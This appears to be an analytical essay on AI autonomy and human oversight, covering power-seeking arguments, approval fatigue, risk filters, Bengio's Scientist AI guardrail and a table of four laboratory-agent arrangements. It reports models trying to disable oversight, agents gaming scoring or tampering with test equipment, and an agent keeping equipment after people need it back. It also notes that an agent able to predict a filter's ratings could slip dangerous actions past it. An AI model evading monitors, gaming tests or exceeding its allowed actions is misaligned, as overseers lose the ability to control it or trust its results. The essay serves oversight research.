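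The calculation above doesn't require a wish to survive, only a goal, a plan, and a prediction that someone may interrupt the plan. It could therefore apply even if LeCun is right to doubt that intelligence brings a wish to survive or dominate. A commenter in the forum discussion *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* expresses the same doubt, saying there is no evidence that such a desire is inherent in intelligence. But if LeCun designed a robot to avoid a flat battery, it would have something close to a survival drive from the start.

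A better objection is that trained systems may not make calculations of this kind. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking because of a common belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. An agent that acts from a collection of habits might never compare disabling its off switch with leaving it alone. Turner still worries about people turning AI models into agents by adding software around them.

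There is some evidence that an assigned goal can be enough to give a model a reason to evade control, without the model inventing a goal of its own. Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which leading language models tried to disable oversight after the researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The nudging limits what we can conclude about ordinary use.

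Byrnes's own argument gives some reason to think origin matters, if "origin" includes the kind of training. In his 2025 essay, he argues that if an agent without social instincts saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn that people who queue get ice cream, but it wouldn't acquire any wish to respect the queue. A language model, by contrast, learns to write what people write, so it tends to pick up their manners along with their facts. He therefore treats a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence of real kindness, but wouldn't do the same for an agent trained mainly on rewards.

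The difference may shrink as developers train language models more heavily on rewards. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects these failures to return in later kinds of AI, because engineers write reward functions in code and can't simply describe in ordinary language what they want.

### How much control people give up

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Adewumi and colleagues agree, citing the earlier paper's finding that the risks to people increase with a system's autonomy and adding 12 arguments of their own. Both groups object to the loss of human control, so a harmless goal alone wouldn't satisfy them.

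The clearest case is an autonomous weapon. Adewumi and colleagues say that a weapon that nobody oversees could pose an existential threat even if it only adapts to changing conditions and doesn't form its own objectives. An army can choose every target category and still lose control of what the weapon does if a school bus drives into the area. Adewumi and colleagues cite a standard for "meaningful human control" that includes the power to suspend an attack. More than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers have signed a letter calling for a ban on weapons beyond such control.

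Their other arguments vary in strength. Attackers can make a neural network misbehave by adding corrupted examples to its training data, sometimes fewer than 50, and oversight gives people a chance to notice. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer, so people can't rely on it alone to find out what the model is pursuing. But bias and job losses can occur under constant supervision. A recruiter who follows a biased ranking of applicants does harm even though she makes every decision herself.

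The cited OECD figures are even weaker evidence. Reported AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose from February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, to more than 600. Far more people were using AI by then, and journalists were paying more attention to it, so the rise doesn't show that autonomy caused the incidents.

The main argument for less oversight is that waiting for people slows things down. An agent that can run experiments all night may find a useful drug months earlier than one that waits for a chemist each morning. Waiting can also be dangerous, as it would be if a car needed permission to brake. Silver and Sutton add that a machine able to adapt could work around broken equipment or respond to a sudden crisis, while a fixed system would carry on as before.

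Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people from the work would make them redundant and deprive them of a sense of value. That would be a real harm, but the reply doesn't address the patient's need for the drug. Their better reply is that people and machines can work together, with a form of oversight that depends on the use. They leave the choice of oversight to developers and others in each field.

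### Approvals that nobody reads

In one of the 12 arguments, Adewumi and colleagues warn that people increasingly accept AI's answers without checking them. If they are right, this decision is harder, because the person overseeing a machine may do the same. Frequent requests for approval could make this worse, because a worker who has approved 300 requests without a problem has little reason to read the next one carefully.

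Suppose an agent asks a programmer to approve 400 actions a day, four of which would do harm. She has an hour a day to review them, and checking one properly takes a minute and a half, so she can check 40. If she picks those 40 at random and approves the rest unread, she will catch an average of 0.4 harmful actions a day.

Now suppose the agent asks only about the 40 actions that a filter rates as riskiest, and these include three of the four harmful ones. She can check all 40 and catch those three. The agent has more operational independence than before, since it takes the other 360 actions without asking, but she has more effective control. The fourth harmful action still goes through, so she also needs a log, a way to reverse mistakes and a way to stop the agent.

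Anthropic's data on its coding agent partly fit this picture, since experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often. The company's internal monitoring likewise filters out all but a few cases for people to review. Such filters help only if they detect the dangerous cases, and an agent that could predict a filter's ratings might find dangerous actions that the filter would rate as safe.

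This weakens the idea that more autonomy always means more risk. Control may improve even when people approve fewer of an agent's actions, and an agent that constantly asks for approval may receive almost no real oversight. The programmer would still need the power to stop the agent under either arrangement.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio has proposed building AI without goals. In a 2025 paper, he and several colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without acting to change it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system would have no task to complete, so it should have no reason to protect itself or gather resources.

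Bengio and his colleagues want it to help human scientists, and also to act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Suppose an agent in a factory proposes opening a valve. The Scientist AI considers two theories of how the pipes connect. One has a probability of 0.95 and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident. The other has a probability of 0.05 and implies a 40 per cent chance. The overall risk is

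0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.021

or about 2 per cent. If the factory allows only actions with a risk below 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the valve, although the more likely theory implies that opening it is safe. A system that kept only its best theory would have let the action through. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the approach.

LeCun would put the guardrail in the objective of the machine that acts, while Bengio would give it to a separate system that doesn't act. That separation helps if the agent's objective is faulty. But the guardrail has to predict harm at least as well as the agent can cause it, and harm from unfamiliar plans is hard for any system to predict.

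A predictor can also become part of an agent without much work. If a company asks it which of ten actions would probably raise profits most, carries out the answer automatically and then asks again, the combined system pursues profit. The model still has no goal of its own, but that does little to protect people from harm by the system. So a developer would have to control how people connect the predictor to other software, as well as how it learns.

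Silver and Sutton provide another objection, although they aren't discussing Bengio's proposal. They think an AI system needs to act in the world to test the ideas it has inherited from human data, and would otherwise become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Human scientists could run the experiments a predictor suggested and give it the results, but that would be slower, and companies that could sell a working agent sooner might not wait.

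### One laboratory agent in four arrangements

An AI agent's goals and its independence call for different kinds of oversight. For example, a chemist might tell an agent that runs chemistry experiments to find the strongest possible glue. Alternatively, the agent might have no assigned task and choose its own experiments, because its designer gave it a reward for novel results. In either case, it could wait for the chemist's approval before each experiment or run the equipment alone all night.

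| Goal origin | Operational independence | Likely failure | Most fitting oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned: find the strongest glue | Low: she approves each experiment | The glue is strong but poisonous, because the request didn't mention safety | Review of instructions before the work starts |
| Internal: novelty | Low: she approves each experiment | Each experiment looks reasonable, but after a month the results are surprising and useless | Examination of the objective and of the overall pattern of proposals |
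| Assigned: find the strongest glue | High: it works alone overnight | At 3 a.m. it overheats the oven to make the glue stronger | Continuous monitoring, with limits on temperature |
| Internal: novelty | High: it works alone overnight | It moves on to ever stranger reactions and keeps using the equipment after people need it back | Power to stop it, through a switch outside its control |

Each arrangement may need more than one kind of oversight. The agent that seeks novelty overnight needs the temperature limits too, and someone should examine its objective before leaving it unattended. But the measure that best suits one row can miss the failure in another. A perfect temperature alarm would do nothing about the poisonous glue, and a supervisor who carefully approved each experiment could still let a useless month go by.

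If the laboratory defined autonomy as operational independence, it would put the two agents that wait for approval in the same category. It would probably review the request for glue and never examine the novelty reward. If it defined autonomy by the origin of goals, the agent that overheats the oven wouldn't count as autonomous because the chemist chose its goal, and it might run unwatched at 3 a.m. On Ferreira's definition, which depends on retained authority, all four agents would count as delegated if she had a mandate she could revoke. The laboratory would then know who was answerable but not which checks to make.

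The rows also depend on identifying the agent's goal correctly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had an assigned task, but they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scoring. Similarly, a glue-making agent that learned in training to care about its test results might tamper with the machine that measures strength. The chemist would have put it in one of the "assigned" rows, and reviewing her instructions wouldn't reveal anything wrong. So even when she chose the task herself, she would need to check what an agent that learned from rewards actually pursues, for example by testing some of the glue on a machine the agent can't reach.
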